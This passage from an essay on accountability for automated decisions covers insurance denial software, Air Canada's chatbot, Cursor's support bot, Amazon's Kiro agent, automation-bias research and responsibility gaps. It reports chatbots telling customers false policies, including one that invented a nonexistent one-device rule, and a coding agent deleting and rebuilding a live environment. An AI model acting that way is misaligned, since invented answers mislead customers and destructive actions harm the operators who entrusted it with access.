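The plaintiffs allege that patients who appeal a denial win about 90 percent of the time, and many reports of the case therefore say that nH Predict is wrong 90 percent of the time. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. If both figures are right, we know almost nothing about how many denials were wrong.

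Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal against 200 and win 180. If the other 99,800 denials were all correct, the insurer made 180 mistakes, an error rate of 0.18 percent. If they were all wrong, it made 99,980 mistakes, or 99.98 percent. In general,

e = a · r + (1 − a) · u

where e is the share of all denials that were wrong, a is the share that patients appealed against, r is the share of those appeals that succeeded, and u is the share of wrong decisions among the denials that nobody appealed against. The figure of 90 percent is r. To say that e is also 90 percent, one has to assume that u is the same as r, so that the people who appealed had neither better nor worse cases than everyone else.

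Patients who appealed may well have had better cases than those who didn't, because someone whose doctor is sure she needs more care has more reason to appeal. But a patient who is confused, exhausted or without family may have an excellent case and never contest the denial. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the denial was a mistake when the insurer made it, since the patient may have sent in new medical records. The calculation above counts every successful appeal as a mistake, so even the 0.18 percent figure could be slightly too high.

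The error rate for denials is also different from the error rate of nH Predict. The program makes estimates even for patients whose care the insurer approves, and an estimate can be badly wrong without leading to a denial.

Federal inspectors have since published better figures. In HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the health department's inspector general examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 percent of the requests. Patients and their doctors or facilities appealed against 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those. HEALTH CARE un-covered gives similar figures for all requests for prior authorisation under Medicare Advantage in 2023. The formula produces these limits:

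| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate | Source of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As alleged in the Lokken suit | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% | HEALTH CARE un-covered |
| All prior authorisation, 2023 | About 12% | Over 80% | About 10% | About 98% | HEALTH CARE un-covered |
| Admission to skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% | HHS OIG |

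The inspectors' figures are more informative because more people appealed. At these rates, insurers would deny 120 of every 1,000 requests. Patients would appeal about 22 of those denials and win about 21, and the other 98 patients would go without the care or pay for it themselves. Unless many of the reversals depended on new evidence, at least one denial in six was wrong.

UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of the denials that its customers contested, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. If an insurer reverses almost every denial that someone contests, its denials save money mainly when people don't object. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replied that the inspectors had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of post-acute care, Connole reports. Those variations may be a good reason to examine requests carefully, but they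 don't explain why the insurers reversed nearly all the denials that anyone challenged.

However, the inspectors' figures may have little to do with nH Predict. naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14 percent of them, while insurers denied 11 percent of those they handled themselves. Insurers later reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's denials on appeal. But these were requests for admission, and the Lokken suit is largely about cutting stays short. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the month the inspectors studied. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, says that naviHealth does use an algorithm to decide them, so one of these statements must be wrong or out of date.

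Evidence from other facilities suggests that an insurer can deny a great deal of care without nH Predict. Becker's reports that naviHealth denied 73 percent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 percent for inpatient rehabilitation. Elkins accepted evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either. Insurers reversed a smaller share of appealed denials in these two settings, 36 and 43 percent according to MedCity News (2026), so more of the denials may have been justified. Reversals were also common before UnitedHealth adopted the program. The American Hospital Association's *OIG* (2018) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 75 percent of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016.

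### Denials in batches at Cigna

Cigna, another large insurer, is defending a suit over a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of which diagnoses justify which tests and treatments. When a doctor sends in a bill, the software checks the procedure code against the diagnosis code, and if they don't match, it puts the claim in a queue for denial. The software follows a written rule, so anyone with the list could predict the result. As far as anyone has shown, it involves no learning model.

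A doctor employed by Cigna then signs the denials. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The plaintiffs likewise allege that doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would take a doctor 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. If the 1.2-second figure is roughly right, Cigna saved most of the cost of medical review while still having a physician's name on every refusal.

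Cigna answers that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also points out that it reviews claims after patients have been treated, so PxDx doesn't deny anyone care. This is an important difference from Lokken's case, although the patient may still have to pay the bill. Nobody needs a doctor to compare two codes, but Cigna could then have told patients that software had rejected their claims because the codes didn't match, and they would have known what to dispute.

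A federal judge in California let part of the suit against Cigna go ahead in 2025. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million people. They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. That is surely correct for small medical bills, since a lawyer would cost each patient more than the bill.

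### Air Canada's chatbot

An Air Canada customer has already won a claim for a much smaller sum. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the reply linked to a page on the same website stating that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the refund and sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline admitted the answer was misleading but refused to pay.

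He took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the first argument implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and he called this "a remarkable submission". Many news reports present his summary as the airline's own claim.

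In February 2024 Rivers decided that Air Canada had committed *negligent misrepresentation*. To prove this, a claimant has to show that a business owed them a duty of care, carelessly gave them false information, and caused them a loss because they reasonably relied on it. Rivers reasoned that a chatbot is part of the website and that the airline is responsible for everything on its website. The airline had not explained why customers should trust one page more than another or have to check one against the other. It had to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.

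Rivers didn't need to know how the chatbot worked. Air Canada gave him no information about it, and since Moffatt used it before the release of ChatGPT, it may have been much simpler than today's chatbots. To hold the airline responsible for a false statement to a customer, Rivers needed only to know that the statement was false and that the airline had published it, and Moffatt had a screenshot. Joan Pryce would find it harder to win this way, because the letter refusing her rent makes no false statement about the scheme that she could compare with another page.

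The decision doesn't bind any court, or even other members of the same tribunal. Air Canada also argued the case badly, relying on its terms for domestic fares without putting the relevant part in evidence. A company with better lawyers could show that it had tested its chatbot carefully, or could display a warning that the chatbot's answers may be wrong. A court would then have to decide whether the customer had still relied on the chatbot reasonably. Although Air Canada had to pay, nobody made it explain why the chatbot gave the wrong answer or whether other customers had received the same one.

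### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, programmers who used Cursor, an AI code editor, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One emailed the company's support address and got a reply from "Sam" saying that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed. Sam was a language model that had produced a plausible explanation for what the customer described.

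Customers repeated the story online and some cancelled their subscriptions. Within hours Michael Truell, a company co-founder, wrote publicly that there was no such policy, that an AI support bot had given a wrong answer, and that a change meant to improve security had probably caused the logouts. He apologised. The company refunded the customer and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

This accountability was informal and involved no law or tribunal. Someone with authority explained what had happened, angry customers questioned him, and the company lost business. It worked quickly because the customers were programmers who compared their experiences in public and could easily switch to another product. People in a nursing home can't do either, and few of them would have known that other families were getting similar letters.

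The name "Sam" made the mistake more harmful because a customer who thinks an employee has told her the company's policy has no obvious reason to ask someone else, as she might if she suspected that a machine wrote the answer. A human support worker who had never heard of the policy could have asked a colleague before sending the email, and the colleague might have noticed that several people were reporting the same fault.

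### Amazon and Kiro

In all these cases, a customer was harmed. Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times is about damage to Amazon's own systems, and whether to blame an AI agent or the engineer who was using it. The agent was Kiro, a coding tool built on large language models. It can make changes as well as suggest them. Amazon is both the vendor and the deployer of Kiro.

The newspaper reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro change part of Amazon's cloud service in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, which disrupted the service for 13 hours. According to the newspaper, Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and no second person had to approve the changes, although this was normally required.

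Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role. A role is a set of permissions for a person or a program working for them. The company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It added that the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also called the newspaper's report of a second such event entirely false.

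The two accounts of the December disruption conflict less than their tone suggests. The disruption required both permissions broad enough to allow the damage and the choice of a damaging action. Suppose 100 engineers hold a role that wrongly lets them delete a live system. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting it by mistake in a given year, there will be about one accident a century. If each uses an agent with a 1 in 100 chance, there will be about one a year. Every accident depends on the misconfigured role, but the agents make accidents 100 times as frequent. These probabilities are invented. A company that gives agents its engineers' permissions needs to know the real ones, but nobody has published them for Kiro.

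If the Financial Times is right, the managers who allowed an agent to change live systems without a second approval should answer for it. Amazon's statement seems to put the responsibility on whoever set up or used the role. Yet after the disruption, the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This was a sensible precaution, and it shows that management could have reduced the risk before December.

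The argument resumed in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing note for a meeting about the outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers working with AI, and said that the newspaper had corrected some of its claims.

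Amazon described the cause of this incident as "unrelated to AI", and blamed its own systems for letting an engineer's error spread further than it should have. Blaming its systems was more candid than the February statement, because it put part of the fault on the organisation. But it's hard to see how the cause can be unrelated to AI if the engineer was following an AI tool's bad advice. Denying that AI wrote any code doesn't answer the briefing note either, because a change made on an AI tool's advice is surely AI-assisted.

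An engineer who got the same advice from a colleague could have asked when the colleague had last followed it, and the colleague might have remembered that the wiki was out of date. Somebody at Amazon was presumably responsible for keeping the wiki current, and that job became more important once a tool began turning old pages into confidently worded instructions.

Outsiders can't settle either dispute, because the logs are private. Amazon says it reviews every incident internally to find the cause, so its engineers may well have had to explain themselves to colleagues. Its customers have had to choose between a newspaper's unnamed sources and a press statement from Amazon, which sells the tool.

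### Comparing the defences

Except for Cursor, which simply admitted the mistake, these companies defended themselves in one of three ways.

| Defence | Company | Who would answer if it succeeded | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software decided | Air Canada | Nobody | Who published the chatbot's answers |
| A person decided | UnitedHealth, Cigna | The doctor who signed | Time spent on each case, and how often doctors departed from the software's result |
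| The user erred | Amazon | The engineer | Logs, permissions and approval rules |

The claim that "the software decided" is the weakest of these defences. If accepted, it would leave the customer with nobody to sue, and the only forum that considered it in these cases rejected it in a few sentences.

The defence that a person decided is better, because a person can give reasons. UnitedHealth's version is plausible, and the plaintiffs haven't yet proved otherwise. But a company that uses this defence should have to say who the person was. UnitedHealth identified the medical directors who had reviewed the named plaintiffs' claims but objected to identifying the rest, saying that thousands of employees had been involved. Elkins ruled that this was not enough. For the defence to hold, the doctor must also have had a real chance to decide differently. A physician who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim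 has signed it without deciding anything, and experiments on human reviewers raise doubts even about those who take longer.

"The user erred" can be true and still leave out most of what a forum would want to know. It is also a convenient explanation for vendors. When an Amazon engineer makes the mistake, Amazon bears the loss whichever employee it blames. If a customer's engineer made the same mistake with Kiro, blaming the user would shift the loss from Amazon to the customer. Vendors can still be sued, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, where a job applicant is suing the company that supplied the hiring software.

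Each defence focuses on the last step, when someone signed a denial or ran a command. By then, managers had decided how long a doctor could spend on a file, what permissions an agent would have and whether anyone would check a chatbot's answers. In the Lokken case, the plaintiffs can now ask for evidence about those decisions, including the savings UnitedHealth expected and how it judged its staff. If the timetable holds, a jury or judge could hear that evidence more than five years after the insurer stopped paying for Lokken's care.

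## Does human sign-off restore accountability?

Suppose the city responds to complaints about its benefit model by hiring a reviewer, Daniel Osei, to approve every decision before the letter goes out. If Joan appeals, the office can tell the tribunal that a person decided her claim, and the tribunal can question him. How useful his answers are depends on what he was able to do before he signed.

### What a reviewer needs

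Daniel needs time to open Joan's file and compare her payslips with her form. He needs to see the payslips because he can't check the decision from the word "refused" alone. He also has to know the work well enough to notice that one payslip covers five weeks, which is hard for someone who has never decided claims by hand or is out of practice.

If he notices the mistake, he must have the authority to reverse the refusal. If the software only lets him add a comment, his approval shows that he saw the decision but not that he agreed with it.

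Daniel also mustn't be penalized for refusing. An HR recruiting director told Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, that once his company's AI system has made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." In Daniel's office, refusing might require a written justification when approving takes one click. The families suing over nH Predict allege that employees who departed from the software's estimates risked dismissal.

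The law can also penalise doctors for rejecting an AI system's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable who had rejected an AI system's recommendation. Doctors who know this have a reason to follow advice they doubt.

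### How much can one person check?

If the office issues 10,000 decisions a week, reviewing them at one minute each takes 167 hours, or about five people working 35 hours. At five seconds each, it takes 14 hours, so Daniel could do it alone in two days. But five seconds isn't long enough to open a payslip, even though it is about four times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each PxDx denial.

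If 3 percent of the decisions are wrong and the reviewers catch 40 percent of those, the number of wrong decisions that pass each week is

10,000 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.40) = 180

A person has now approved each of the 180. The reviewers also catch 120 errors, which takes about 83 minutes of work per error if they spend a minute on each decision. The city might well find this worth paying for, since each error could cost someone their rent.

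A more accurate model makes the reviewers' job harder to justify. If only 0.3 percent of decisions are wrong, reviewers catch 12 errors in the same 167 hours, or one every 14 hours or so. They read an average of 333 files for each one that contains a mistake. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) cites Bastani and Cachon (2025) as finding that motivating people to stay vigilant can become more expensive as AI errors become rarer.

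Suppose a careful check costs Daniel effort that he values at 10 cents and always finds any error, and the office pays him a bonus for each error he finds. For checking to be worth the effort, the bonus must be at least $3.33 when 3 percent of decisions are wrong, and $33.33 when 0.3 percent are. The office pays about $1,000 a week in either case, but it gets a tenth as many corrections at the lower error rate.

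Reviewers may therefore check too little without being lazy or gullible. *Delegation and Verification under AI* uses a mathematical model of a worker who weighs the personal burden of checking. It finds that a very small difference in people's ability to verify can produce sharply different behaviour. In the model, some workers do better with AI, while others rationally delegate too much and check too little.

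### Automation bias

Psychologists studied automation bias, the habit of accepting automated output too readily, in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and later studies have often tested doctors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Even the most experienced group rated 46 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 percent when it was right.

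More recent experiments have used language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate mistakes. These doctors averaged 73.3 percent and the others 84.9 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

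The training evidently didn't protect them. But the experiment had no group that worked without AI, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from trusting bad advice.

Rosbach and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 trained experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's suggestion. The suggestions improved the estimates overall, but the study also found a 7 percent rate of automation bias, meaning that an expert gave up a correct first answer for a wrong suggestion. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. More time may therefore help Daniel less than expected if he sees the model's answer before forming his own.

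The evidence from public administration is weaker. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This is some reassurance about bias towards machines, but less about errors, because an official who defers equally to both will still approve a wrong answer.

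*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research on people working with AI. It warns that detailed explanations of each output, though an obvious remedy, can overload reviewers and so encourage them to accept the output. It also describes the opposite error, in which people reject an accurate system after seeing it fail once.

### An AI tool or an AI employee?

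What a company calls its system may also affect how carefully people check it. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23 percent said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what.

About a week later, the researchers gave the managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. Managers in human resources got job descriptions and those in finance got budgets. The documents were identical within each field, but the researchers randomly varied who had supposedly drafted them. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool themselves, others that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest that it was Alex, a human employee who reported to them. After an attention check, 813 managers remained in the sample, and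 713 of them submitted reviews that the researchers could score.

On average, the labels had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Wiles and colleagues found an effect only when they looked separately at managers whose companies already put AI agents on a chart.

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | Change if "AI employee" | AI agents on chart: AI tool | Change if "AI employee" |
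|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, out of 100 | 48 | −0.4 | 44 | −6.9 |
| Planted errors caught | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for further review when a needless request was costly | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

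The accuracy score combines two things. Recall, R, is the share of the planted errors that a manager found, and precision, P, is the share of her flagged passages that really contained errors. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a manager flags ten passages in documents with 20 errors, and seven of the flags are correct, precision is 70 percent, recall is 35 percent and the score is 0.47, or 47 points. Among managers with AI agents on the chart, the "employee" label lowered the score by 6.9 points from 44, or about 16 percent. It also raised requests for further review by 44 percent.

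If these managers made up the same 23 percent of the final sample, there were only about 190 of them, or roughly 60 for each label. The researchers assigned the labels at random but not the employers, and companies with AI agents on the chart are larger and more often in technology. Wiles and colleagues tested company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI as explanations, and none reproduced the pattern. The shift in responsibility is the least certain result, because the difference between these managers and others is significant only at the 10 percent level. The March 2026 draft is marked preliminary.

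The press made the finding sound much more general. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, Fortune, 2026) reported that managers who received the AI employee's document found fewer errors, without mentioning the subgroup or the lack of an average effect. Boston Consulting Group, where several of the researchers work, did the same in its summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), which gives a figure of 18 percent fewer errors. That is close to the relative fall in recall, from 37 to about 30 percent, so it may be the same result on a different measure.

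Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, written for an MIT research group, did report the null result. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, in the human resources magazine HRD, says the paper's July 2026 version still finds a 16 percent fall only among managers with AI agents on the org chart. Both articles also say that managers checked a human's work most carefully, but in the March draft, managers across the whole sample checked Alex's work no better than the tool's.

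Kropp told Fortune that managers who requested further review were "passing the buck", which seems unfair. The experiment paid managers to request it if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and the average manager caught fewer than half. Someone who knows she has checked badly should ask for help. The risk in a real company is that the second reviewer assumes the first one read the document properly.

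### Who gets the blame afterwards?

In the Wiles experiment, managers divided responsibility for a draft that had harmed no one. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 people in total, in which people assigned responsibility after something had gone wrong. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that processed loans and made a mistake, such as rejecting applicants in a discriminatory way. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and the story didn't show who had caused the mistake.

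Participants held the person more responsible when the partner was an AI system, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. In the experiment with the largest effect, the person's average rating rose from 51 to 66. The effect appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the person, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to *perceived autonomy*. Participants saw the AI system as bound by its instructions and the person as someone who could have acted differently.

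The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and all four experiments were about imaginary bank loans. But *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result from a different story. In one version, an AI system told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person did it. In another, the person gave the instruction and the AI system carried it out. In both, participants judged the person to be more of a cause and more to blame than the AI system. This is less surprising than the loan result, since anyone who hacks bank accounts when told to has done something wrong.

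People also blame machines. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors and judged stories of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. Each read two of four stories and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. About 36 percent assigned some fault to the system.

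The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Jurors often moved at least part of the AI system's share to the victim or the user rather than all of it to the company. This happened in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI system, depending on how the researchers calculated it. That range is too wide to say how common the shift is, but the result suggests that ruling out blame for the machine doesn't automatically put the blame on whoever deployed it.

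These findings can be reconciled with the Wiles experiment, in which some managers assigned more responsibility to the AI system, because the two studies made different comparisons. Wiles and colleagues compared two names for an AI system before any harm had occurred, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one after harm had occurred. A manager could therefore feel less responsible for ALEX-3's draft, check it less carefully, and then get more of the blame than if Alex had written it.

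Perceived autonomy could also explain both results. If most people see AI systems as bound by instructions, they will blame the person. A manager whose company gives AI agents job titles may see them as more independent and so assign them more responsibility. The Wiles figures fit this explanation only weakly. Managers took about 4 points more responsibility for the AI employee's draft than for the human employee's at companies without AI agents on the organization chart, but about 6 points less at companies with them. These estimates are uncertain, and no study has yet followed the same people from the review of the work to the assignment of blame.

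### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes this blame a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system over which she had little control, and this protects the system's reputation.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits this description in part. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was supposed to watch the road but had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators criticised both her and Uber, which they faulted for poor safety procedures and for not supervising its operators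 properly. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

Vasquez could have watched the road and braked, so she had some control and the crumple zone doesn't excuse her. But Uber had earlier cut its staffing from two people per car to one, and Bainbridge had warned decades before that even motivated people can't watch an uneventful process for long. A forum that questioned only Vasquez would have missed Uber's decision to rely on one person's attention.

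Office workers can be in a milder version of the same position. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 American workers who used automated systems, including five at banks where software approved or refused loans. Some of the systems in the study may have followed written rules rather than learned from data. A banker said of the software's refusals that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan. All he could tell the other was that he didn't know why.

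Lee and colleagues call such a worker the *explainer-of-record*. They call the underlying problem *accountability-authority asymmetry*, meaning that the worker answers for a decision the system made. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. The managers thought the software had missed something important, but it gave them little opportunity to add that context or change the result.

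The interviews show that this isn't inevitable, though a sample of sixteen people recruited through mailing lists and flyers can't show how common it is. The six doctors in the study used systems that made suggestions, and they kept the authority to decide. They wanted information that would help them check the output. One radiologist, for example, wanted the system to flag images that differed from those it was trained on. The bankers instead needed reasons they could give a customer and a way to correct the decision.

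### When does review help?

Laws and policies often require a person to oversee automated decisions, as the EU's AI Act will for high-risk systems. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies give officials and the public false confidence in flawed systems and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the staff who operate them.

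Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then examine and reject that justification. In Joan's city, the office would have to show how many mistakes reviewers like Daniel catch, because his signature alone wouldn't be enough evidence.

His criticism of the policies is persuasive, but reviewers do catch some errors. The managers in the Wiles experiment caught about 41 percent of the errors in the tool's drafts, even though they had only four minutes for each document if they read all five. Michigan's fraud findings were also wrong less often when staff had taken part, although the cases may have differed. If Daniel's office stopped reviewing, it would send out 300 wrong decisions each week instead of 180.

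Whether review helps depends a good deal on whether the reviewer is better at the task than the AI system. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI system, and to do worse than the system when the system was better. Daniel is therefore most useful for claims where he has information that the model lacks, such as how a local employer pays its staff. For routine claims that the model handles more accurately, he may introduce as many errors as he removes.

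Some of the best evidence from real work comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial included more than 100,000 women. In the AI-supported group, a neural network gave each mammogram a risk score, and one radiologist read most of the images while two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image. Screening detected 29 percent more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44 percent fewer readings. Results published in 2026 showed that cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group.

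The trial had no group screened by the AI system alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. It does show that an organisation can reduce human review without worse results if it concentrates review where the risk is highest. But the conditions were unusually good. The radiologists were specialists who saw the images themselves and made the decision, and the researchers followed the women long enough to find out which cancers the screening had missed.

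A benefit office rarely learns which of its refusals were wrong, because many people never appeal. It could still test its reviewers by mixing in claims that experienced caseworkers have already decided, some with a wrong answer attached. If a reviewer approved most of the wrong answers after five seconds each, and a manager had assigned him 10,000 decisions a week, a tribunal would have good reason to question the manager.

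## Is there a responsibility gap?

Suppose the tribunal questions the manager and finds that she gave her reviewers enough time and checked how many mistakes they caught. Suppose everyone else involved in refusing Joan's claim was just as careful. Joan has still fallen behind on her rent, and nobody is to blame. This would be a responsibility gap. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether AI systems create such gaps and how much they matter.

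### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias raised the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He first argues that the operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, which gives her control over it and makes her responsible for how she uses it. If she burns down her house while using a candle properly, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

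Matthias thinks that this way of dividing responsibility fails for machines that learn. His argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The people who build and operate a learning system can't fully predict or control what it will do.
3. Society will go on using such systems, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
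4. Some harms will therefore occur for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that keeps learning from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the lift had changed its settings since it began running. The lift was also bound to make some mistakes because it learns by trial and error. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats that as a separate question.

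Engineers can freeze a benefit model's weights after training so that, unlike with the lift, they test the same model that will later decide claims. They still can't test every possible claim or predict from the weights how the model will handle a new one. So the second step, that nobody can predict the system, holds only in a weaker form for Joan's office.

The third step, that society can't do without such systems, is harder to accept for benefit claims than for the work Matthias had in mind, such as planetary exploration and automated diagnosis. Cities decided benefit claims for decades without neural networks, and Rudin argues that a readable model can often match an opaque one. If the office could have bought a readable model that worked as well, it chose one it couldn't predict.

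### Is using the system the culpable act?

Some critics therefore look for responsibility in the decision to use the system. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) consider a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour. They argue that she can be culpable for that decision, even if she could not have foreseen a particular crash. They find it more controversial to blame the developers, who have less power over such decisions.

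Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, the harm an autonomous machine causes may be blameless. If it isn't, people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

A manager can know a good deal about that risk without being able to predict any single decision. Suppose a model decides 500 claims a week and tests show that it gets 1 percent of them wrong. The office should expect about five mistakes a week. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of a week without any is

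0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

or less than 1 percent. The manager can't know that Joan will be one of the five, but she can be almost certain that there will be someone like Joan.

Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind because knowing how lifts perform on average doesn't guarantee that a lift will make no errors. That's true, but the manager doesn't need a guarantee to prepare. She can set up a quick appeal before the first letter goes out. If she doesn't, she is responsible for that omission, even if she couldn't have foreseen Joan's refusal.

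But expecting mistakes doesn't by itself make her culpable. Caseworkers make mistakes too, and an office that waited for a perfect method would never help anyone with rent. If the risk was reasonable and the appeal process was good, there will still be some harm that nobody is to blame for. Matthias would call this a gap, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call it a blameless harm, but they needn't disagree about what anyone did.

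*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and that two more precise concepts should replace it, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. People do use the word "gap" for situations that need different remedies. In Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times, somebody may well have been responsible for the disruption, and outsiders need evidence to tell who. If nobody was responsible, more evidence won't identify a culprit, and someone has to decide who should bear the loss.

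### Does a gap matter?

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can include new technological entities. This challenges Matthias's first step, which treats knowledge and control as fixed conditions for responsibility. People do adapt their practices this way. For example, they expect a dog's owner to answer for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. But flexibility doesn't ensure that people hold the right person responsible, and the moral crumple zone shows that they may blame whoever was nearest.

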